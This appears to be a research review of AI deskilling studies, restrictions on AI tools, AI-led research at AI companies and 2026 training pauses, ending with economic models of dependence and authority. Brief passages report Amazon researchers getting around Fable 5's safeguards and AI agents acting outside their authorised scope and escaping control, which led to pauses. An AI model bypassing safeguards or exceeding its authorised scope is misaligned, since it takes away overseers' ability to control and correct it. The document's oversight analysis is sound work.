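In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) chose a task closer to scientific work. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers write two small programs with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the engineers had used Trio before, and about half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

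The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had written the code by hand scored 67%. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, the gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The engineers who coded by hand ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that this group scored higher because it had to work out what was wrong.

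Scores also varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who handed over all the coding finished fastest and scored 39%. Four others who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code took longest and scored 24%. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and scored 65%, nearly as high as the engineers without AI. Two had the AI write the code, then asked it how the code worked, and scored 86%. Because the groups were so small and people chose their own approach, these differences justify another experiment but not firm conclusions.

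Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned how students practised mathematics at a large Turkish high school. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost. Some practised with their textbooks and notes, and others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which included material from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave students hints rather than the answer.

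Students did better during practice with AI. When it was taken away, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm. Both programs used GPT-4, so the difference came from the tutor's design. Bastani and colleagues say that students without GPT Tutor's safeguards used the AI as a "crutch".

The tutor prevented a loss but wasn't shown to teach students more than they would have learned without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that earlier experiments with guarded assistants also haven't shown gains over people who had no AI. In the paper's own experiment, people received feedback intended to stop them from asking for ready-made answers. The paper concludes that this may preserve learning, but that improving on unaided practice remains a further challenge.

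Even a randomised study can be hard to interpret when participants choose how often to ask for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles that made it cheaper for some participants to ask a simulated AI for help, and those participants asked more often. Participants who had asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, but people who were weaker at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask. In the study's statistical model, later skill was more strongly linked to how much reasoning people still did themselves than to how many times they asked for help.

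### Doctors with decades of practice

None of these experiments shows that people get worse at what they already do well. The best-known evidence for that comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

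*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a relative decline of 21%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

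The study is observational and has no group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could explain the decline. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and that busier or more tired doctors may find less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

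She also worries that the earlier and later patients differed, and they did. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) mentions another objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first measure, the average number of adenomas per examination, supports this objection only weakly. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20%, about as much as the main measure, but varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. The second, the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more to patients, stayed at about 0.06. If the doctors lost any skill, it was probably in spotting the less dangerous growths.

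Budzyń and two colleagues answered their critics by calling the study "hypothesis-generating" and asking for proper trials. One of them, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the next study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

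| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The researchers had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep some of the improvement, but they found no evidence of that.

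The Norwegian trial is better evidence than the Polish study because the researchers planned the removal in advance and followed the doctors for longer. Still, it doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a true fall of up to about five percentage points, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they had no reason to lose skill.

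### Refusals, outages and a ban

In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that AI made experienced programmers 19% slower on their own open-source projects. It began a second study that August with 57 developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that the design stopped working well because too many people no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

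Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

Among ten developers from the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the study was missing the developers and tasks that AI would help most.

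The developers had a median of ten years' experience and presumably still knew how to program, so their refusals aren't evidence of skill loss. They were avoiding the extra time and effort they believed working without AI would take, and METR warns that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which makes it easier to turn down tedious work. But people who would rather give up the pay than the tool are close to depending on it, and they are the people a removal experiment most needs to include. As more of them refuse, the participants in such experiments will increasingly be those who rely on AI least.

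An outage takes the tool away from everyone, whether they agree or not. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examined outages of an AI assistant that suggested replies to call-centre customers' messages. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before the company introduced it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions. Reading hundreds of good replies is useful practice for writing replies, although copying the answers to hundreds of fraction problems seems to be worse practice than solving them.

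ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 because of a dispute over personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared what programmers there and elsewhere in Europe posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. In the short term, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code than before, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The same ban might do more harm now, because the model they lost was far weaker than today's and determined users could get around the block.

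### What people do with the effort they save

A decline in one skill may be worth accepting if people become better at something more important. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on the Polish study, call this skill reallocation. If the AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can give less attention to watching every frame and more to exposing the whole surface of the bowel, telling which growths matter, and deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs for when the AI is absent or misleading.

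The argument is reasonable, but the Polish results don't support it well. If doctors had become better at exposing the bowel, they should also have found more adenomas on days without AI, but they found fewer.

Some astronomers make a similar case for research. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of laboratory that uses AI to format plots and debug routine programs so that its members can spend more time designing experiments and interpreting results. It contrasts this with a laboratory whose main product is capable scientists, and which uses AI mostly as a tutor. The paper doesn't claim that either type is right, and it doesn't measure where the saved time goes.

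*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. In the answers, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% work that had been beyond their reach, and 12.4% new kinds of work, mainly building for AI agents and directing them. Many also said they had learned new skills. The developers work for a company that sells AI and were describing their own progress, and nobody tested them without the tool. Work that someone can do only with AI may be valuable, but it also makes them dependent on AI in a new way.

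Better evidence would come from testing people on the higher skill after taking the AI away. Shen and Tamkin's quiz partly did this, because it included questions about the ideas behind the library as well as about reading code and finding errors. The engineers who had used AI did worse on the questions about ideas too. But they may not have had time in a half-hour session to use the saved effort for anything else, while a researcher who saves a day a week for five years might have that time.

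### Whether people can still check the result

Control depends less on whether people can do a task alone than on whether they would notice if the machine did it badly. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing this on scientists. Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers write software both with AI and without it. With AI, the typical participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median score on technical questions about the code they had just produced fell from 100% to 87.5%.

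Someone who understands seven eighths of a program can still check most of it, but the mistake may be in the eighth they don't understand, and there is now twice as much code to check. Shen and Tamkin's result is more worrying for control, because their participants' largest losses were on the questions that asked them to find errors.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin measured how often people accept a wrong answer. Liu's assistant already had the correct solutions, and Shen and Tamkin's could supply correct code whenever someone asked. To measure directly how well people check the AI's output, researchers would have to plant mistakes in it after people had used the tool for a while, and compare how many they caught with how many new users caught.

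The results on skipping may matter more to scientists than those on fractions. Checking is often tedious, and a scientist who leaves out a check usually suffers no immediate penalty, much like the participants who pressed the skip button. But scientists have reputations to lose, unlike people earning a few dollars for an anonymous online test. How much this discourages scientists from skipping checks is unknown, because hardly any of the participants in these experiments were working scientists.

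A scientist can also check some results without the skill that the tool replaced. A biologist can see that AlphaFold's prediction contradicts her X-ray data without knowing how to predict a protein's shape, and a proof checker will reject a false step even if the mathematician is out of practice. Skill loss threatens control most where checking a result takes the same skill as producing it, such as reading a program for errors or re-examining the lining of a bowel.

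A field can tolerate many members losing a skill if enough others keep it and have the time and authority to inspect their colleagues' work. Experiments on individuals can't show how many are enough. If beginners learn less because they practise with AI, as happened in Turkey with GPT Base, the field won't notice for years, since the people who learned without AI are still working. When they retire, the field could run short of people who can check work, even if no individual ever forgot anything.

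*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sums up the field evidence for such losses as one contested study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings, and notes that research on earlier technologies suggests the opposite. The evidence that beginners learn less when AI gives them answers is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments, including one in real classrooms. That problem is also easier to fix, by changing the tutor. For experienced people, van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals regularly switch the AI off for practice and record performance with and without it separately. Laboratories could do the same. This would slow some days' work, but they would learn about a decline while they still had people who could reverse it.

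## Events that show who can restrict, stop or redirect the tools

In an experiment, researchers can take a tool away and then give it back. Outside the laboratory, the company that owns an AI tool can restrict it as far as its contracts allow, and a government can order the company to restrict it. Both have happened since 2024. The harm a restriction does depends partly on users' alternatives.

### AlphaFold 3

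DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, but *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024) appeared in Nature in May 2024 without the new version's code. AlphaFold 3 predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including DNA and many drugs, so it is worth much more to drug companies than AlphaFold 2.

At first, biologists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a DeepMind website. The site allowed ten predictions a day, barred commercial use and offered a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist who had designed a new molecule couldn't test it there. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same owner as DeepMind, had no such limits.

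More than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter to Nature, objecting that nobody could properly check or build on AlphaFold 3 without its code. DeepMind released the code in November 2024. Academic researchers can now run AlphaFold 3 on their own computers, but they have to ask DeepMind for the trained model and may not use it commercially or train a competing program on its predictions.

By then they had alternatives. The start-up Chai Discovery had released a similar program, Chai-1, in September, and a group at MIT released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that allows commercial use. Both groups could work quickly because DeepMind's paper described the method in detail and the measured protein structures are public. DeepMind's decision gave it close control over this kind of prediction for only about six months.

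### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it from all customers three days later because of a US government export control order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, even those living in the US, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

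The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first statement on his blog. The order reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, also applied to its own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later tested the method and found that several less capable models, including a competitor's, could do everything described in Amazon's report.

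The government lifted the order on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

Users could switch to other companies' models or to Anthropic's older ones, which the order didn't cover. Few can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. The same order would have done far more damage if laboratories had built a year's work on it. The suspension is strong evidence that a government can stop a tool within hours, but weak evidence of how much that harms people who depend on the tool.

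Anthropic also tightened the model's safeguards before it returned, adding a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A scientist whose harmless request is flagged therefore gets help from a weaker model, but she at least knows this and can report it in her methods.

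Anthropic also promised the government computing power for its own research and earlier access to the company's most capable models, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. These promises give officials some influence over later models without another order. Most of what is known about the episode comes from Anthropic, including the statement that government researchers consider its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

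### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Cursor, an AI coding program, lets developers choose between models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor in mid-August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days.

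OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It pointed out that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), IDC also saw a commercial advantage for OpenAI, because it sells a competing program called Codex. Both motives may have contributed to the decision.

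OpenAI acknowledged that the decision would hit developers hardest, although they had done nothing wrong. Developers could still pick another company's model within Cursor, move to Codex, or, as IDC notes, keep using some OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. But OpenAI said it wouldn't supply any future models to Cursor, so those who kept using its models there would have been left with older ones.

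The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the program Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement has stronger protections on how people use the models and includes Astra, the model OpenAI had planned to withhold. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

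OpenAI never switched anything off, so a developer who spent September moving her work to another model didn't need to. She couldn't have known that at the time, and the 76 days' notice was useful only to people who acted on it. A count of actual cut-offs would leave out cases like this, in which OpenAI still changed what a developer did.

### GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber capabilities before anyone outside the company relied on them. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety rules. The version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers got the full capabilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

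The restriction mostly affects security researchers, who have to look for the same weaknesses as attackers to fix them. They can apply to OpenAI, or to Anthropic for Mythos 5, but Anthropic also limits its model to selected partners. A university group that neither company accepts has to use weaker models. On 6 November OpenAI launched a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

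There are good reasons to keep such capabilities away from criminals, and for now the companies decide which researchers to trust with them. For work with dangerous viruses or radioactive material, universities normally decide which staff to trust, under government rules.

These four events made the news because they were sudden or affected many people. A price rise that one laboratory can't afford, or a classifier that blocks a biologist's question, rarely leaves a public record. Well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often suppliers restrict research, and they probably make restrictions look more dramatic than they usually are.

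### Computing power at universities and companies

Researchers could avoid these restrictions by training their own models, but few have the computers to do so. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In early 2024 Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. The Washington Post reported that Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 graphics chips, about one for every 5,000 that Meta planned to own. Comparing a whole company with one research group is a little unfair, but Stanford is also far richer than most universities.

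For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth had access to the best chips of the time. Khandelwal and colleagues also found a way to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on four chips in 18 days. The original training took 64 chips three days, so they reduced the total from 192 chip-days to 72. But the largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters, and a similar saving would not bring them within a university's reach.

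Companies run short of computing power too, and then they choose which customers to serve. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, to keep enough capacity for existing ones, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A doctoral student who wanted to subscribe that month couldn't, even if a colleague already had access.

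Open-weight models reduce a laboratory's dependence on the developer. The developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with a big enough computer can run the model, and nobody can remotely switch off a saved copy. The laboratory can also rerun an old experiment with exactly the same version, which a rented service may no longer offer. It still depends on the developer for improvements, and it can't explain the model's answers any better than it could a rented model's.

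Getting a big enough computer is a serious obstacle, however. The open-weight model Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80, so a laboratory needs at least 13 of them just to load the model. Smaller models fit on one machine but can do less. Many researchers would have to rent computers to run the largest models, so they would again depend on a supplier, though they could usually choose among several.

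Governments have started to provide computers for research. The UK's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Meta had planned to own about 64 times as many the year before. In the US, a task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in 2023 and estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A smaller pilot began in 2024, partly with computing donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Clubic relays a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, so just over two months of those payments would cover the task force's six-year plan.

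Even so, public computers let scientists set the research goals. Scientists apply for time with a research proposal, which other scientists judge. With a company's model, they can study only what the company's terms and classifiers allow. But public programmes of this size can't train anything like Fable 5 or Astra, so they give scientists most control over projects that need only moderate computing.

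### How much of AI research AI now leads

AI companies have delegated more of their research to AI than anyone else. They use their own models, so no outside company can take the models away, but their staff may no longer be able to direct and check the work.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading when it works at a level Anthropic calls AL4, in which the model takes the lead and people supervise. This is a much stricter measure than the share of code Claude writes, because a person can decide exactly what a program should do and still have Claude write every line. Anthropic had reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May.

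Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might give Claude too much credit. However, if the rating model had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been at least 10%, and it was less than 1%. A constant bias can therefore explain hardly any of the rise. But the bias may have grown, because there was little work in February in which Claude's role was hard to judge, and probably a great deal by August.

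The percentage also depends on what one counts. If Claude leads 26 short pieces of work and people lead 74 that each take ten times as long, Claude leads 26% of the pieces but only about 3% of the hours. The word "supervise" doesn't specify how closely people check the work, and supervisors who approve everything keep only formal authority.

OpenAI similarly announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

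The interventions show that the agents still make mistakes and that people notice them. If the rate falls next year, the agents may have improved, or their supervisors may have stopped looking closely. Planting errors in the agents' work would help OpenAI tell which.

People can control delegated work most easily when a program can score the result. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had designed quantum circuits, sequences of operations for a quantum computer, for eight kinds of calculation. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* says the model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no one intervening between rounds. Some of the circuits were at least ten times as efficient as published ones. People had chosen the calculations and what counted as a better circuit, and they could test the finished designs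 without knowing how Claude had found them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Like most research questions, these didn't come with a scoring program. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

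The original authors were well placed to judge because they had spent months on the same question and knew where it was easy to go wrong, though they may also have preferred their own way of answering it. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and both companies have released stronger models since. Still, the study shows why the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it can be trusted with. The agents finished the part that takes most of the time, but the results weren't good enough, and only people who knew the subject could tell.

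### The training pauses of 2026

A company that controls its AI research should be able to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work in 2026, which is a partial test of that control. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which AI agents acted outside their authorised scope.

| Announced | Company | What it halted | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
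| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

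Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

In August, OpenAI used the pause in training to make its research systems more secure and monitor more of its models' activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. The company began releasing Astra six days after it restarted the large training run. After the September pause, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version, but kept selling its existing models and released GPT-6 Cyber in November. The new products don't show when training resumed, since OpenAI could have trained them earlier.

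Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's November delay came from a decision to require better security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) than the company had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

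The pauses show that both companies could still stop important work for weeks, even with competitors close behind. But the companies chose what to stop and when, and neither withdrew a product that customers relied on. A harder test would be having to stop at a bad moment for longer than the company wanted, as Anthropic had to with Fable 5.

Neither company has quantified the losses from its pauses. OpenAI mentions "a real competitive cost" in an essay of 30 November, as summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Amodei gives a better idea of the scale in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), where he writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week pause would use up nearly half its lead. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Tech Trenches'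 *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one, so nobody can confirm the delay. The one piece of supporting evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, which had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so even the blogger believes that Anthropic moved something. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are to have much the same access as employees, which may make independent checks easier. A pause that a company considered and rejected would still be very hard for outsiders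 to discover.

Neither company wants to stop for much longer, and it is doubtful that either could. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that Altman wrote in September that by pacing he doesn't mean stopping. The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had told his staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other companies, but that some might not agree. A company that stops alone can hold back its own models, but its competitors may build similar ones.

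Both companies therefore want rules that bind everyone. In its November essay, OpenAI proposes shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with the first threshold depending on whether people can still monitor the models. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait before using a new model to build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers this a step in the right direction but far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants American companies to pause as soon as possible while their government tries to negotiate an international agreement.

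Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company itself decides what qualifies. Older versions of Claude can still be used for the restricted research during the wait.

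Anthropic has shown that it can delay a new model, but not that its researchers could manage without the ones they already use. It could test this by having a few teams work without Claude for a month, much as hospitals could switch off the AI that spots polyps. It could then publish how much of the work now led by Claude those teams were able to do.

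## Economic and sociological models of delegation and power

A company can have power over a laboratory for years without using it, so a record of past events may not show it. We can at least use a theoretical model to work out what that power depends on and what would reduce it. A sociologist and two economists built useful models long before language models existed, and AI researchers have recently added one that covers whole institutions.

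### Power as someone else's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people "powerful" without saying over whom. The same person may dominate one colleague and obey another, so power belongs to the relationship between two parties. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and proposed that it equals B's dependence on A:

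$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

B's dependence on A rises the more B wants something A can provide, and falls the easier it is for B to get the same thing elsewhere, allowing for the expense and effort of switching. Emerson gave no formula for combining these two factors because he thought only experiments could supply one.

Suppose a laboratory has a project that needs a very capable language model. If only one company's model is good enough, that company can double its price or forbid the laboratory to publish comparisons with competitors. The laboratory will accept such terms as long as the project is still worth doing. If three companies' models are good enough, the laboratory can switch to another company instead.

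The company also depends on the laboratory, but usually very little, because it has millions of other customers. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage. Two large companies can have much more equal power. Anthropic, for example, reportedly rents data centres from SpaceX, and both would suffer if the arrangement ended. This balance doesn't cancel their power, because each side can still get large concessions from the other.

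Emerson thought that unequal relationships tend to change, since the weaker side looks for a way out. His theory allows for exactly four changes that restore balance. A laboratory could:

- want the result less, for instance by moving to questions that don't need the model;
- find another source, such as an open-weight model;
- make the company value the relationship more, usually by giving it status;
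- join other laboratories, so that the company has to deal with all of them at once.

Status is useful because the giver loses little by granting it and the recipient may want it badly. Mathematicians can grant some to OpenAI, which wants them to accept its proofs as important. That may be why OpenAI approached several of them about an advisory board. Biologists tried to act together in their open letter about AlphaFold 3, but the competing programs that soon appeared probably did more to weaken DeepMind's position.

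The weaker side can also change its values so that it no longer minds giving in. Emerson called this cost reduction and separated it from the other four because it doesn't change who has power over whom. The cancer biologists in Ratti's example, who came to want classifications of tumours instead of mechanisms, may have done something similar. They would probably say in a survey that they were content with their tools, but they would depend on those tools as much as before.

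Emerson briefly reported two experiments on small groups. People conformed more when they cared more about belonging to the group, and less when other groups accepted them. These results support both factors in his account of dependence, but companies and laboratories may behave differently from small groups of volunteers.

### Whether a tool can hold power

The parties in Emerson's theory are people or groups, and power shows only when one of them demands something the other would rather refuse. A telescope makes no demands, so it shows no such power over an astronomer. The equation also gives an absurd answer for the astronomer's power over the telescope. Because the telescope has no goals, its dependence on her is zero, so she would have no power over it even though she can point it wherever she likes. The theory describes parties that both want something, so it doesn't cover a person's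 control of a tool.

An astronomer's dependence on a program gives power over her to anyone who can withhold the program. If nobody can take away or disable her copy, her dependence gives nobody power over her, even if she can't work without it.

It is less clear whether Emerson's theory applies to AI agents. He used "goal" broadly enough to include rewards that people obtain without consciously seeking them, so his theory may not require a conscious party. An AI system that regularly withheld its work until people gave it more computing time would come close to meeting his definition, whatever was going on inside it. Most refusals by today's AI systems don't meet it. When a classifier blocks a biologist's harmless question, the demand comes from the company that set the rule. The agents that exceeded their authorised scope in 2026 did escape control, but not by bargaining with people who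 needed them, so this theory can't explain those incidents.

It also leaves out influence that meets no resistance, as when a geologist picks a question because AI can answer it quickly. Understanding her situation requires a model of what happens when people take advice.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide with

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control over it, and top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. A subordinate has real authority when he knows more than his superior and the superior can do no better than agree.

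In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The superior learns which project is best for her with probability $E$, and the subordinate learns which is best for him with probability $e$. If she knows, she chooses her favourite, which is worth $B$ to her. If only he knows, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. On average it is worth $\alpha B$ to her, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected benefit is

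$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

where $g(E)$ is the cost of her own investigation.

Aghion and Tirole mention a thesis adviser and a student as one such pair. A scientist and a machine can fill the same roles. Suppose the scientist must choose which of several molecules to make and test, and a good choice is worth 1. At first she finds the best one with probability 0.6, and the machine finds its preferred one with probability 0.5. Some years later the machine has improved, and she puts much less effort into her own search.

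| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist finds the best molecule | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Machine finds its preferred molecule | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Her own knowledge decides | 60% of cases | 10% |
| The machine's advice decides | 20% | 85.5% |
| Nobody knows, so nothing happens | 20% | 4.5% |
| Expected benefit before effort costs, if the machine's choice suits her 80% of the time | 0.76 | 0.784 |

In both columns, she has the right to turn down every proposal the machine makes. But if she did so in the later situation, she would find a molecule to test only one time in ten.

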